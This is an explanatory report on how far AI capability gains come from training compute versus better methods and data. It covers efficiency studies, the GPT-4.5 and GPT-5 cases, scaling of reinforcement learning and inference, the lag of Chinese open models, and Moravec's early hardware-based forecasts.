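The study left out ten reasoning models because it had no data on the extra compute they use to answer. Including them lowers the share of frontier progress explained by training compute, though compute remains the largest factor. The sample ends in March 2025, so the 80 to 90 percent figure describes the years when developers mainly built larger models and may not hold for later years.

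### A 41-fold spread within one company

Even with developer, period and compute accounted for, some models use compute far more efficiently than others. Mertens and colleagues found that a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performs as well as one at the 10th percentile that used 41 times the compute. With equal compute, if the less efficient model scored 50 percent, the other would score about 78 percent. On a harder mathematics benchmark the gap is 186-fold, probably because only some developers trained specifically for mathematics.

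Compared with small developers, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute, Microsoft 60 times and Nvidia 61 times. These figures reflect more than engineering skill. DeepSeek's figure is too low if the study counted its models' inactive parameters. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic, textbook-like text, and their compute total leaves out what another model used to generate that text.

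Two models from one company can also differ for reasons that have little to do with general ability, such as extra training on exam-style questions. The 41-fold spread is therefore poor evidence that a developer could make its next frontier model 41 times as efficient by copying its own best recipe. But it does show that we can learn little about any one model from its training compute, even though compute explains much of the difference between models thousands of times apart in size.

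### Image classifiers and earlier language models

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu had used a similar approach on image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), fitting a formula to 124 models. The formula multiplies two S-shaped curves, one for compute and one for the number of training images, so a shortage of either limits accuracy. Both curves shift with the calendar year, which stands in for better methods. A year of progress in methods raised accuracy as much as a 2.5-fold increase in compute, so methods doubled effective compute every nine months. The 95 percent interval for the doubling time is 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to yearly growth of 8× to 1.4×.

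The summary *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022) attributes about 45 percent of the improvement to compute, 45 percent to algorithms and 10 percent to more data. The split depends on which models are compared. Compute accounts for 35 percent of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet50, a design from 2015, and 44 percent of the improvement from AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a much larger Transformer from 2020.

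In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and others adapted the method by letting the effective number of parameters and tokens in Hoffmann's scaling law grow by a fixed percentage each year. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. The preferred version, fitted to 231 models, gave the eight-month halving time. Compute and data scaling account for 60 to 95 percent of the performance gains, and better methods account for the rest.

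| From | To | Share from larger models and more data |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-2 (2019) | 75% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 93% |

Scaling accounts for more of the progress in later comparisons mainly because compute budgets grew quickly. The researchers found no clear sign that methods improved more slowly after the Transformer appeared.

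The formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that efficiency might be growing as much as nine times more slowly than estimated. The large developer effects in the 809-model study suggest that the assumption is badly wrong for recent models, but they don't show the direction of the bias.

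### Why estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from 3× to 60×

If training compute grows 5× a year and efficiency grows 3×, compute accounts for 59 percent of the growth in effective compute on a log scale. Compute's share falls to 41 percent if efficiency grows 10× a year, and to 28 percent if efficiency grows 60×. Published estimates of efficiency growth cover this whole range.

| Source | Comparison | Efficiency gain per year |
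|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers, same accuracy | 2.5× |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Same loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Average shared progress on MMLU-Pro | about 3.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models on the capability index | 6× |
| Ho and colleagues | Later, cheaper models at a similar level | 10× (median) |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | Cheapest model yet at each level | 16× to 60× |

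The last two rows measure catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some model has already reached. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index by Artificial Analysis. For each level of the index, MIRI drew a line through the successive models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and took the slope as the rate of catch-up.

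Frontier progress is the gain that better methods bring to the most capable models. It is harder to measure because it requires comparing those models with ones nobody built, such as a 2023 design trained with the compute of 2025.

Catching up is easier than leading because a follower can train on the stronger model's answers, knows that the goal is achievable, and can often read how others reached it. The leader may also have wasted compute to get there first. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues note that a careless analyst could extrapolate this to an annual gain of 5¹², or 244 million-fold. Selecting the model with the least training compute at each performance level adds another bias, because it favors models whose compute has been underestimated or whose developers tuned them closely to the test.

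The 809-model study produces both kinds of figure from one dataset. While shared methods improved 7.5-fold, the least compute a major developer used to reach a score of 15 percent fell 50-fold, or nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. Even spread over the full two and a half years of the sample, these falls are 5× and 36× a year. The 50-fold fall ends with Minitron 4B, which Nvidia distilled from a larger model, and Minitron's compute figure leaves out the compute that went into that larger model.

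Estimates for the frontier alone still disagree, largely because compute and release date rise together. Ho and colleagues write capability as

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the gain from compute and b the quality of the methods. A low k means that compute explains little of the observed improvement, so methods must explain more. To find k without mixing in better methods, they compared models of different sizes within the same family, because Meta had trained those in nearly the same way. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an efficiency gain of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. But this rests on only three families with four models each. The Llama 2 family implies 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 family 20×, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1× to 50×.

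The study also ran a regression on every model with a compute estimate. When the regression ignored release dates, k was 0.22 and efficiency grew about 3× a year. When it included them, efficiency grew 20× a year, which implies that k was only about 0.12. Including dates changes the estimated growth rate almost sevenfold, so the data can't precisely separate the effect of compute from that of time.

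The estimated pace of algorithmic progress also depends on the performance target. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that early models can reach an easy target with modest extra compute, so better methods appear to save little. A hard target might require almost unlimited compute with the old method, so the saving looks enormous. For image classifiers, switching from an easy target to a hard one changes the estimate about tenfold.

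The catch-up figures deserve little weight in predicting when the best models will improve, because a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. They are more useful for predicting how soon many other developers will be able to afford to reproduce an existing ability.

### How much of the algorithmic progress is better data

These studies all measure the progress that compute doesn't explain and usually call it algorithmic, though it also includes gains from better training text. In the 809-model regression, the gain from better data counts toward the period term if everyone improves their data, the developer term if one company keeps the data to itself, and the remainder if the data was chosen for a single model.

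Epoch AI credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the best argument that data explains most of the efficiency gain. Developers used to train on largely unfiltered web pages. They now use heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to perform, and pay specialist companies to produce more. One of those companies, Surge AI, had over $1 billion in revenue as of August 2025. Over the same years, the basic design of language models changed much less. GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency rose 10× a year, the newer model would be nearly a million times as efficient, which a few changes to the network can hardly explain.

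Distillation shows how much data can matter. DistilBERT, distilled from a larger language model called BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities with about 3 percent of its training compute, an efficiency gain of more than 30-fold when measured by training compute alone.

Controlled evidence supports the same conclusion. In Patel and Han's small training runs, six years of improvements in text helped more than six years of improvements in methods. Gundlach's figure is 1.6× a year with data and model size held fixed. If the total gain is about 3× a year, data and other factors would account for more than half of it on a log scale. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different tests.

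There is also evidence that distillation doesn't explain most of the gain. When Ho and colleagues added distilled models back into their data, they estimated a gain of about 5× a year, close to the 6× they found without them. But the sample without them probably still included some distilled models, because developers rarely disclose distillation.

If developers choose data to match popular tests, part of the measured progress may not carry over to other work. Ho and colleagues compared capabilities estimated from benchmarks that major laboratories report with those estimated from benchmarks they don't. The reported benchmarks gave slightly higher estimates, but the difference equalled less than three months of frontier progress and was not statistically significant. This makes it unlikely that tuning to particular tests explains most of the improvement. It doesn't rule out a broader bias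 towards easily tested skills, which both groups of benchmarks would share.

### A consistency check with the capability index

One can use the ECI to test whether the estimated effect of compute fits the observed pace of progress. If a given increase in compute raises the index by a known amount, and training compute grows 5× a year, the yearly gain these imply should be no higher than the index's total yearly gain.

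Ho and colleagues report their slopes in the paper's original units, which need converting to points on the published index. In the original units, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.81 (June 2024 version) or 1.97 (October 2024 version). Epoch AI puts the two models 20 points apart on the published index, so one original unit equals about 24 points using the June version or 29 using the October version. The slopes are per e-fold, an increase by a factor of 2.718, so growth of 5× is 1.61 e-folds.

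| Source of the slope | Points per e-fold | Points per year from 5× compute |
|---|---|---|
| Model families (k = 0.168) | 4.0 to 4.9 | 6.4 to 8.0 |
| All models (k = 0.22) | 5.2 to 6.5 | 8.4 to 10.4 |

According to Epoch AI, non-reasoning models have gained 6 points a year, while the frontier has gained 14 a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At the top of the range, compute alone should have added 10 points a year to the non-reasoning models. Everything else their developers did would then have made the models worse by 4 points a year, which is hardly believable, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong for these models.

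The most obvious possible explanation is the slope. The higher value comes from the regression that ignored release dates, so it includes some of the benefit of better methods. The lowest estimate, 6.4 points a year, is close to the observed 6, but it would attribute all of the gain to compute and none to better methods or data. Compute may also have grown more slowly than 5× for non-reasoning models, since that rate describes frontier models of every kind and has a margin of error. Developers may have saved their best data and post-training for reasoning models. The conversion adds uncertainty too, because Epoch AI refits the index as new models and benchmarks arrive, and a one-point gain may take different amounts of compute at different points on the scale.

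The comparison never held methods and data constant, so the mismatch doesn't show that compute has stopped helping, and subtracting the compute estimate from 14 doesn't measure the effect of reasoning. With that subtraction, compute's share of the frontier's progress would range from 46 to 74 percent, depending on the slope. The lower figure also fits partly because Ho and colleagues chose b to account for whatever compute left unexplained, so adding the two parts must give roughly the observed total.

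The change in the pace of progress is better evidence that compute isn't the only cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best index score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, while training compute kept growing at roughly its earlier rate. Steady growth in compute can't by itself explain why progress became nearly twice as fast, unless each increase in compute suddenly started producing larger gains.

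It is less clear which change was responsible. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best on three measures of capability. On those measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast after an initial jump. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. Several changes also arrived within a few months of one another, including greater use of inference compute and more post-training in which models learn from the results of their own attempts. Both use compute that estimates of training compute often miss, so some of the extra progress may still come from hardware.

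## Cases in which training compute and capability came apart

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the largest model in its GPT series. Six months later it released GPT-5, which was much more capable and probably took far less compute to train. In a regression over hundreds of models, a pair like this is scatter around the line, but studying individual cases can show whether compute had come to matter less or developers had found another use for it.

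### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

In May 2026 Epoch AI gave these estimates for the two models and some others.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 142.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | Likely | 137.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |
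| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |

GPT-5 scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 with about a sixth of the estimated training compute. Their uncertainty ranges, 146 to 158 for GPT-5 and 135 to 143 for GPT-4.5, don't overlap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out three days before GPT-4.5 and beat it by 4 points with less than a tenth of the compute.

The compute figures are less certain than the scores. Epoch AI based its GPT-4.5 estimate on satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and other evidence, which suggest that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 percent utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high ends about 5.7 × 10²⁶. The GPT-5 figure is little more than an informed guess, but it would have to nearly double to reach the low end of the GPT-4.5 range.

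Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet can't be used to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores, because Epoch AI inferred it from the model's scores. The estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is based on training cost instead. Anthropic said that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, which Epoch AI converts to between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Some people took GPT-4.5 as evidence that larger pre-training runs were no longer worthwhile. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes that OpenAI was dismayed to find GPT-4.5 worse at coding than an older, smaller Claude model. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, extrapolated from Meta's Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the trend predicted. Llama 3.1 can also be used to predict GPT-4.5's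 gain on the ECI. Between its 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions, compute rises 32-fold and the index rises 13.5 points, or 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, GPT-4.5 should have scored 11 points higher than GPT-4, since it used about 18 times as much compute, and it scored 12 points higher.

Pre-training therefore seems to have brought the usual return. But Meta used nearly the same methods across its models, while GPT-4.5 came two years after GPT-4 and should have gained several more points from better methods. Compute still helped, but the model was disappointing for its date.

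Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's smaller training run to better post-training. Most developers had been using about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. From about September 2024, new post-training methods let them cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. For example, a model that had needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

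OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time and compute for the necessary trial runs and did not have enough suitable training problems, while Anthropic was ahead in coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to run. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood lists prices of $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $5 and $15 for its predecessor GPT-4o. Lockwood also quotes an OpenAI engineer who explained that the company had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single cluster had enough compute.

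OpenAI's need for chips still grew. Epoch AI estimates that its spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. With price-performance growing 1.49× a year, that would buy about 2.7 times as much compute. Based on Epoch AI's inputs for chips, training days and rental prices, the final run of GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest known run, cost between $0.13 billion and $1.2 billion. Most of the budget around that time therefore went to other work, such as experiments.

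Training-compute figures for GPT-5 may also understate the compute needed to produce it if OpenAI trained it on text from a larger model, because they leave out the compute used to train that model. To settle the question, OpenAI would have to publish the number of active parameters and training tokens, the post-training compute and the source of any synthetic text.

Epoch AI expected the dip to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 percent of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training compute in eight months, and any further growth would require a larger total. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 2026, when the model ranked in the top two on the index. But the prediction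 remains unconfirmed, because Grok 4 was still the largest known training run in September.

### How reasoning models use compute

GPT-5 is a reasoning model, a type that began with previews of OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. These models differ from earlier ones in how developers train them and in how much they write before they answer.

The training method is reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with a known result or programs that must pass a set of tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and a checking program marks each one right or wrong, so nobody has to write out the solution. Training then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. If the attempts at a problem all fail or all succeed, there is no difference between them for the model to learn from, so the problems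 have to suit its level.

Reinforcement learning (RL) provides less information per unit of compute than pre-training. Pre-training corrects the model on every token, whereas in RL the model may generate thousands of tokens for a single score. But that score reflects whether the answer is right, which users care about more than how well the model predicts text.

A reasoning model can also use more inference compute for each answer by writing out intermediate steps, checking them and trying again. DeepSeek's R1, which has 37 billion active parameters, needs about 7 × 10¹² FLOP for an answer of 100 tokens. If it first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it needs about 100 times as much.

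### Returns to more training and longer thinking

When OpenAI announced o1, it published charts showing how the model's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose with reinforcement learning (RL) compute and with inference compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reads the charts as showing that 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from roughly 33 to 66 percent.

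Each tenfold increase in RL training compute improves performance about half as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute, so the same gain takes twice as many orders of magnitude. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, concludes that it typically takes 10,000 times as much RL compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. OpenAI's later results for o3 fit this estimate. The AIME score rose from about 26 to 88 percent as RL compute increased 10,000-fold from the start of o1's training to the end of o3's.

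Ord argues that RL brought large gains only because developers started with so little of it. Raising RL compute from 1 percent of pre-training compute to 100 percent roughly doubles the total. Another 10,000-fold increase in RL compute would multiply the total by about 5,000, which would take more than five years if training compute grows 5× a year. He expects most further gains from RL to require longer reasoning, which, unlike a training run, developers pay for every time someone uses the model.

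In its reply, Epoch AI accepts that RL helps largely by teaching models to use longer answers well. It disputes the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes and the charts contain few data points. The figure is also very sensitive to how much each tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance. If better methods doubled that gain, matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute would take 100 times as much RL compute, not 10,000 times.

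Epoch AI also doubts that long reasoning will stay expensive. To reach about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December. Because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Across tasks, Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Part of that decline may be an artefact of benchmarks, because small distilled models do unusually well on them. The cost of the hardest tasks that models can do at a given date may still rise.

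A controlled study gives a clearer picture of RL than OpenAI's charts do. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri and colleagues, 2025) fits this curve to the share of attempts that succeed:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the RL compute that brings half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. Khatri and colleagues measured the success rate every 100 training steps by having the model make 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems. Suppose a model starts at 20 percent with a ceiling of 60 percent and B = 1. It reaches 40 percent at C_mid, 56 percent with ten times that compute, and just under 60 percent with a hundred times. Beyond that point, more chips hardly help, and further progress requires a change that raises A.

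A larger model is one such change. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey with later updates, reports that the study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. A mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters used a sixth of the RL compute to match an 8-billion-parameter model, and then overtook it. Pre-training therefore still matters, because a stronger starting model gains more from RL. The one-sixth figure doesn't include any extra compute used to pre-train the larger model.

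It is less certain that developers can locate the ceiling in advance. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the plateau usually appears only late in training, after more compute than most researchers can afford. Before the plateau, a simpler formula in which the score rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute fits just as well as the formula with a ceiling. Both explain over 99 percent of the variation on average, but their forecasts are less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. The forecasts are reliable only up to about twice the compute of the fitted runs, which is far too short a range to test a claim about 10,000-fold increases.

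### Did the link break, or did the spending move?

After GPT-4, the link between capability and the compute used in the final training run became weak. Over the next two and a half years, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, even though the compute of the largest runs grew 5× a year. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, estimated compute tripled and the ECI rose 24 points. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that a tenfold increase in compute adds 9 to 15 points, so the extra compute explains only about 5 to 7 of the 24.

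DeepSeek's models offer a closer comparison, because the company built R1 by post-training its earlier model V3. Epoch AI estimates that training compute rose 6 percent from V3 to R1, from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the ECI rose from 133.1 to 139.9. At the usual slopes, a gain of that size would take three to five times as much pre-training compute. Erben and colleagues put post-training at roughly 20 percent of R1's total, which is still far less than the extra pre-training compute needed for the same gain. Long reasoning may not account for the whole gain, though. In March 2025 DeepSeek updated V3, which doesn't write out long reasoning, and the new version reached 137.2 at the same listed compute. The update may in turn have benefited from what DeepSeek learned while building R1.

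On this evidence, a small amount of compute used in a new way improved capability as much as a much larger amount of pre-training would have. The gain came from better methods, but capability still depended on hardware because developers then expanded both RL and inference. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, spending on compute was growing about 3× a year at OpenAI and 4× at Anthropic. Those totals include the cost of serving customers, so they don't show how much of the growth improved the models.

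If the reasoning gains had come mainly from RL's low starting point, progress should have slowed once RL became a large part of the budget. In September 2025 Epoch AI thought RL's growth couldn't last much longer than a year, yet in November 2026 it still described the ECI frontier's rise since September 2024 as linear. Either developers found more compute for training, or RL became more efficient, or longer reasoning contributed more. Ord favours the last explanation in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. Developers could settle this by publishing each model's RL compute and its scores at several fixed limits on reasoning length. Ord would be right if the scores at a fixed length had barely moved.

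### How far behind are laboratories with fewer chips?

Export controls limit Chinese developers' access to advanced American chips, so their models are a rough test of how much hardware matters. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and OpenAI spent even more.

Chinese factories are far from closing the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory for its chips as Huawei does in 2026, and gets nearly three times as much compute from each gigabyte. Together, these make Nvidia's output about 200 times Huawei's. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11×, but the advantage per gigabyte should grow to 9×, which still leaves a factor of about 100. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia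 with the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, roughly 5 percent of the estimate for Colossus 2. (Epoch AI's own comparison gives 7 percent.)

The capability gap looks much smaller. Many Chinese developers release open models, whose parameters anyone can download, so studies of open models largely measure Chinese ones. From January to May 2026, the best open model trailed the best closed model by an average of 8 points on the ECI. Epoch AI estimates this as a four-month lag, counting an open model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the lag grows to six months. The frontier advances 14 points a year and so takes about seven months to gain 8 points, which makes four months a generous estimate. In Epoch AI's comparison by country, Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by seven months on average since 2023.

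*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares how well open-weight and frontier models can attack computer systems. It uses 70 short tasks and several longer attacks on simulated networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but only the older Opus 4.5 on the longer attacks. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months between open-weight and frontier models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has more recent results.

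| Test | Date | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, near-ties count | January–May 2026 | 4 months |
| ECI, higher score required | January–May 2026 | 6 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | July 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, long simulated attacks | July 2026 | up to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

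A lag in months is also a poor measure of the current distance to the leader. yaroslavvb (2026) found in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

With equal methods, a model trained on a tenth of the compute should score 9 to 15 points lower. The observed gap of 8 points is what we would expect from three to seven times less compute. Chinese developers therefore do better than their compute predicts, but by less than "ten times less compute, four months behind" suggests.

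### Why the gap is only months

**Efficient engineering.** The most striking comparisons involve the least efficient American training runs. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in January 2026, slightly outscores Grok 4 but used an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, 1/86 of Grok 4's. However, it came out six months later, and Epoch AI suspects that Grok 4 was inefficient for its size. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b allows a fairer comparison.

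| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 140.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 140.8 |
| GLM-4.6 | Zhipu AI | September 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 141.4 |

Alibaba's model is clearly ahead of the other three, which are almost level. OpenAI may not have put its best methods into a model it gave away, but the table shows little sign of a general Chinese advantage in efficiency. Epoch AI adds that American laboratories can afford more experiments, pay higher salaries and read whatever their Chinese rivals publish. The training compute of OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models of 2026 would show whether Chinese developers are more efficient at the frontier, but neither company has disclosed it.

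**Training on stronger models' outputs.** Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on text from its Claude models. About 4 billion tokens from DeepSeek's R1, a small amount of training data, are enough to transfer much of its skill, and MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion from Claude. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 73 percent on the AIME math exam, compared with R1's 80 percent, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored only 29 percent. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that such copying reduces the compute a developer needs several-fold, but not tenfold.

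However, MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if copying were enough. They may instead be rediscovering methods that others have shown to be possible. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* finds that the gap repeatedly widens when a leading laboratory develops a new method, then narrows as the others work out how to reproduce it. Knowing what share of Chinese training data comes from American models' outputs would help to distinguish copied answers from independently reproduced methods.

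Chinese developers can smuggle American chips or rent them in other countries, so they may have more compute than their known spending suggests. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will keep preferring Western chips for training, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Legal imports could matter even more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s (a successor to the H100) to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

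A model's active parameters and training tokens determine its pre-training compute, whatever chips the developer used, so hidden chips can't explain how an individual Chinese training run produces such a capable model with so little compute. At 40 percent utilisation, about 5,600 H100s could deliver the estimated total for Kimi K2.5 in a month. A site as large as Horinger could deliver it in about two days if its chips reached the same utilisation, but a run the size of GPT-4.5's would take more than four months. Extra chips would matter more for experiments, generating training data and serving users. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. If that is true, Chinese hardware can already support large runs. Developers' total chip-hours, including rentals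 abroad, would show how large the compute gap is.

**Benchmark tuning.** Developers may train their models to do well on popular public tests. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. Part of this difference may be spurious, because testers often run open models through outside companies that may degrade their performance.

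Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of test matters. In July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that a new Moonshot model rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks. AISI and its American counterpart then tested K3 on 41 real vulnerabilities in the Chrome browser. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models. The gap may reflect tuning for benchmarks, but it may also arise because hacking is a special skill and developers restrict access to their most capable hacking models, which leaves followers fewer outputs to copy.

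If the private benchmarks are right and the true gap is nearly 16 points on the ECI, a compute shortage of roughly 12- to 55-fold would produce a gap that size. A tenfold shortage would then explain most of the lag, and there would be no Chinese efficiency advantage to explain. Running every model at full quality on unpublished tests across many subjects would show whether the gap is closer to 8 points or 16.

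## Forecasts made from hardware trends and how they turned out

People have forecast AI from hardware trends since the 1970s, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to check how accurate the forecasts were. Most of the forecasts estimate how much computing the brain does, extrapolate the price of computing to find when a machine that can match it will be affordable, and predict human-level AI for that date.

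### Matching the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave an early version of the argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976). He compared AI with flight. Birds and insects had shown that flight was possible, but inventors struggled while their engines were too weak. With enough power, even a bad design gets off the ground, and engineers can then improve it by experiment. He thought AI researchers were wasting effort on clever shortcuts for machines with far too little computing power.

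Moravec estimated that the human brain was roughly a million times as powerful as the PDP-10, a standard computer in AI laboratories. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons and that each can switch on or off once a millisecond, which gives 40 trillion bits per second, and he rated the PDP-10 at 10 million bits per second at most. Computing had been getting ten times cheaper every five years. Moravec expected microprocessors to cut the price a hundredfold in the next five years and another tenfold in the five after that, so a million dollars would buy the power of a human brain by about 1986.

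In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), John McCarthy, who ran the AI laboratory at Stanford, saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power. He thought existing computers might be enough if someone programmed them well. His best objection was that if power was all that was missing, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate human-level vision on a single picture. A slow computer can do whatever a fast one can, given enough time and memory. By Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 needed 160,000 seconds, or 44 hours, to process one picture as fully as a person does, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

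Moravec's answer in the essay is that faster machines let researchers compare many schemes by experiment. Few people will find the right program if every trial takes two days. But this is a weaker claim than the one the flight analogy suggests. If hardware is an aid to discovery, knowing the brain's computing power helps little in predicting when the discovery will come.

Moravec later replaced the neuron count with a comparison between a piece of nervous tissue and a program that does the same job. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he started with the retina, which detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. Robot vision programs need about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS,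 or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec's estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as the retina. He offered chess as a check. Deep Blue's specialized chips did the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of his estimate, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

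Moravec's account of AI's disappointing early decades is more persuasive. Computer power in general grew 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS because research groups bought ever cheaper machines. According to *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, AI researchers used $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations by the late 1980s. After 1990, the power available to each program doubled every year, and programs began to recognise speech, read text and steer cars across the country.

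That is better evidence for hardware than a chart on which everything rises together, because the researchers' machines got no faster for thirty years while the number of researchers grew. But it is a single episode, told by an advocate, and learning methods also improved after 1990. The argument has since gained supporters. New Savanna (2026) quotes a former Oxford vision researcher who spent months designing network architectures, saw a simple system with far more pre-training compute beat them in early 2021, and then discovered that Moravec had made the same argument 45 years earlier.

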